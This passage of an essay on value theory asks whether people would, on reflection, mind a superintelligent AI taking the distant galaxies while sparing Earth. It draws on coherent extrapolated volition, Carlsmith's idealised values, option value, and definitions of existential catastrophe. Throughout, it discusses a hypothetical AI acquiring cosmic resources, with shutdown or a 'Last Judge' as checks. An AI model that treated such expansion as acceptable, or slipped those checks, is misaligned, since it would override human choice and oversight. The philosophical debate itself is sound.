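His proposal for a superintelligence, *coherent extrapolated volition*, applies this to everyone alive. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes they shared. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives a later version, in which the AI does what most existing humans would predictably want in common after this process.

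Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might cancel out a weak and confused one among 60%, so agreement here isn't decided by majority vote. People who are indifferent would not oppose the 80 million who care about the galaxies, but those 80 million are 1% of humanity and may be too few to direct such an AI by themselves.

Yudkowsky also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about. Suppose people's distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today can understand. He thinks that would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor one for filling people's lives with cheesecake now. By the same reasoning, a fair chance that people will come to treasure the galaxies might be enough to stop an AI from using them up, but not enough to start settling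 them. While writing the paper, Yudkowsky had second thoughts about building such rules into the AI from the start, because humanity might then find it too hard to replace them with better ones.

Some supporters of the proposal expect it to give a definite answer about the galaxies. One predicts in an online discussion that starting from a single person's brain would lead to the same result as starting from everyone's. This supporter argues that the universe has so many resources that the supporter's own selfish wants would be satisfied almost immediately, leaving the rest for the welfare of other minds. If most people are like this, an AI that took the galaxies would take nearly everything they would have a use for after reflection, even though they feel nothing about galaxies today.

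This prediction depends on people still caring about others after reflection and eventually having no selfish wants left to satisfy, but it doesn't require them to be very altruistic.

Yudkowsky is less confident, and considers the possibility that only 20% of people would turn out to be nice. The other 80% might then support a rule that lets anyone do anything with their own computers, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The rule would pass because it would harm none of the voters except the few who care about fairness. Similarly, an indifferent majority could let an AI have the galaxies. Yudkowsky doesn't want the programmers to rule out such outcomes in advance, because that would impose their own values on humanity. He would let them switch the AI off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome and decide whether to allow it.

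### Which reflection, and whether people would follow it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is sympathetic to the idea that what is valuable for a person depends on what an ideal version of that person would value. But in a 2021 essay on the limits of such idealised values, he doubts that anything determines a single ideal version. He imagines a version of himself with complete information, which he thinks would require a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors, for reasons the present Joe can't understand. The patterns are probably not conscious. In the thought experiment, Joe can create either that world or one full of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has simply become an alien.

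Galaxy Joe's project would look to most people much like what an unbounded optimiser might do with a galaxy. If reflection could lead people to value such a project, it is less clear why people today should prefer their reflective selves to the AI.

Carlsmith considers several ways to choose the right kind of reflection and finds problems with each. Even with complete information, a person would still need a way to settle conflicts between the things she values. She might settle them using her present views about how to reflect, but those views may be confused, and she would have no way to correct a bad method. Asking which method her ideal self would choose is circular because the method shapes what that self approves of, just as a person brainwashed into loving paperclips would approve of the brainwashing.

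In one of his examples, an altruist learns that a certain novel would turn her into an egoist, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. Her considered values are selfish if ideal reflection includes reading the novel and altruistic if it doesn't. Someone who now cares about distant galaxies could be in the same position, and then there may be no fact about whether she would still care on reflection.

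Carlsmith does expect different ideal versions of a person to agree on some things. He thinks hardly any of his own would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and all the plausible ones would consider torturing cats a mistake. A person's ideal versions would probably all reject an AI that filled galaxies with suffering minds, but they might not all reject one that left galaxies dark and empty. Carlsmith thinks a person could reject the result even if every version agreed. He treats idealised selves as advisers and decides for himself how far to listen to them.

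MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that different people would reach the same values. People today agree on the importance of health, wealth and freedom partly because these help with almost any aim. Once everyone has plenty of them, people will turn to what they value for its own sake, where they agree much less. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their values may move much further apart as they do more.

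AI Impacts quotes an example from Carlsmith of how far apart people's values could be. Classical utilitarians want to maximize happiness and minimize suffering, while negative utilitarians want only to reduce suffering. They think alike in many ways today, but with enough power, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would empty it. An AI that kept the galaxies lifeless would horrify the first group and suit the second. Reflection could therefore make people care much more about the galaxies and agree much less about what should happen there. AI Impacts adds that it is unclear whether people would still disagree after extensive reflection.

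MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think objective moral truths, if they exist, would guarantee agreement in practice. Such truths would probably strike most people as strange, so people might learn them without acting on them, or avoid learning them in case they felt obliged to act. If there are no such truths, reflection leaves too many choices open. Even two classical utilitarians would still have to agree on which experiences are best and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently.

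People may also not want to act on the values they would hold after reflection. In an example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, a woman wants to buy her partner a birthday present but suspects that after countless years of reflection she would spend the money differently, because she could no longer justify putting her partner first. She will probably buy the present anyway. Explaining the arguments to her may not help either, since some would be as hard for her to follow as an argument for online privacy would be for a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC.

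This weakens WORSE USE more than CONCERN. An AI can conflict with someone's considered values even if she would never have acted on them. But if people would have ignored those values and used the galaxies for private luxuries, the AI hasn't kept the galaxies from being used for the welfare of other minds.

MacAskill thinks he is much more likely to have strong cosmic-scale preferences on reflection if humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge on the same views. If their views would diverge, he expects his preferences to stay closer to common sense. An AI that converged with humans on reflection might use the galaxies much as reflective humans would wish. His concern for the cosmos would then be strongest in the case where a reflective AI is least likely to disappoint him, although an unbounded optimiser might never reflect on its goal.

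### Keeping options open

People who can't tell what they would value on reflection might still want time to find out. Hardly anyone has thought about whether it matters if an AI burns a galaxy's hydrogen, and future people may care more than people do now. If people keep the galaxies and later decide they don't want them, they can let the AI have them then, but they can't get back hydrogen the AI has already burned.

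Bostrom (2013) argues in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* that if people are deeply uncertain about their ultimate aims, they have good reason to preserve and improve their ability to recognise what is valuable and steer the future towards it. Yudkowsky likewise wants his AI to leave options open wherever it can't predict what people will decide.

If the AI waited a thousand years for people to reflect, it would lose only about 4,000 of its 20 billion galaxies, or one in five million, because about four pass out of reach each year. People would give up only what the AI had offered for a quick answer. If there is a 10% chance that this reflection would lead people to value the galaxies as much as Earth, giving them away today has an expected loss of a tenth of Earth's value, which is a lot to give up for a dollar per person.

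One reply is that this gives later preferences unjustified authority. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000. Most people today think the later Americans were right, at least about slavery. But MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the process that led to modern values also shaped people today, so it isn't surprising that they prefer those values. Values can change because people learn something, but also because of conquest, fashion or a persuasive novel. If people in a thousand years love galaxies because of a religious teaching, it isn't obvious that anyone today should accommodate that preference.

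The argument for waiting can also rest on the weaker assumption that later preferences count for something. Future people would be choosing about the universe they live in, so their views matter for reasons beyond their wisdom. Someone who has thought hard and concluded that only Earth matters still has less reason to wait. As one reader of Carlsmith's essay points out, the more certain a person is of her values, the more she could lose by deferring to a process that might change them. The case for waiting is strongest for people with no opinion, who may be the majority when the question is about distant galaxies.

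Another objection is that the value of keeping options open depends on who ends up choosing among them. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out that if indifferent or malicious agents come to control the future, they will decide about settling space by their own preferences, and keeping options open cannot prevent the harm they do there. If a cruel dictatorship might one day rule Earth, keeping the galaxies available to humanity also keeps them available to that dictatorship. Someone who cares mainly about suffering could reasonably prefer to let a harmless AI have them now.

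### Losing potential while living well

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens the early extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". If such a threat comes true, it is an existential catastrophe, even if everyone on Earth goes on living well.

His figures show how this could happen. If Earth supports a billion people for another billion years, it will have room for about 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He puts the potential of the reachable universe at 10³⁴ years of biological human life or more, which is 10³² such lives. People left with only Earth would therefore keep

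$$\frac{10^{16}}{10^{32}} = 10^{-16}$$

of that potential. Counted this way, an AI that spares Earth and takes everything else does almost exactly as much damage as one that kills everybody.

A defender of the indifference view can object that Bostrom has built this result into his assumptions. Before giving any numbers, he assumes that the value of lives adds up, as in his argument about astronomical waste, and that people who don't exist yet count as much as those who do. He acknowledges that this is a simplified version of one class of moral theories. But anyone who accepts those assumptions has already rejected the indifference view, so calling the AI's expansion an existential catastrophe gives no further reason to reject it.

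Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining such a catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether losing every galaxy but the Milky Way qualifies depends on how value is counted. It easily qualifies on the total view, but not if one flourishing galaxy already provides 99% of the value humanity could add. Greaves also considers measuring catastrophes against human extinction, but notes that this picks out very bad events only if extinction is enormously bad, which is less clear on a person-affecting view.

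Defining catastrophe as a loss of "potential", which could mean losing the chance to choose, may not be as neutral as it seems. Greaves suggests that, on the best understanding of potential, this amounts to a loss of expected value, so people who disagree about what is valuable will still disagree about which events count. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* also raises the questions of how much potential must be lost and whether the event must look catastrophic. Both questions would be hard to answer for an AI that quietly took half the galaxies.

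Bostrom's descriptions of harm support different conclusions about an AI that takes the galaxies. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, the worst harms either kill people or do lasting damage that leaves them far less able to live as they hope to. People who aspire only to a good life on Earth would suffer no such harm if this happened. In 2013 he described the worst severity as death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. The AI would inflict neither on anyone who was ever alive, so it would meet this description only if people who are never born count as victims.

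It also matters who "humanity" includes. Bostrom uses the word to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which could include the AI itself. If what the AI does with the galaxies is desirable, it might then be fulfilling humanity's potential. Greaves similarly allows that even an unfeeling AI that replaced humanity might not be a catastrophe if it went on to create many other beings with good lives. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, but *Are existential risks just about humanity* explains that he doesn't mean to leave out the value of other animals or the environment. Someone who wants the galaxies left wild could therefore count the loss of that wildness under his definition too.

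Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe doesn't have to be bad all things considered, although he expects most would be. A person could therefore agree that an AI caused one by taking the galaxies and still not mind.
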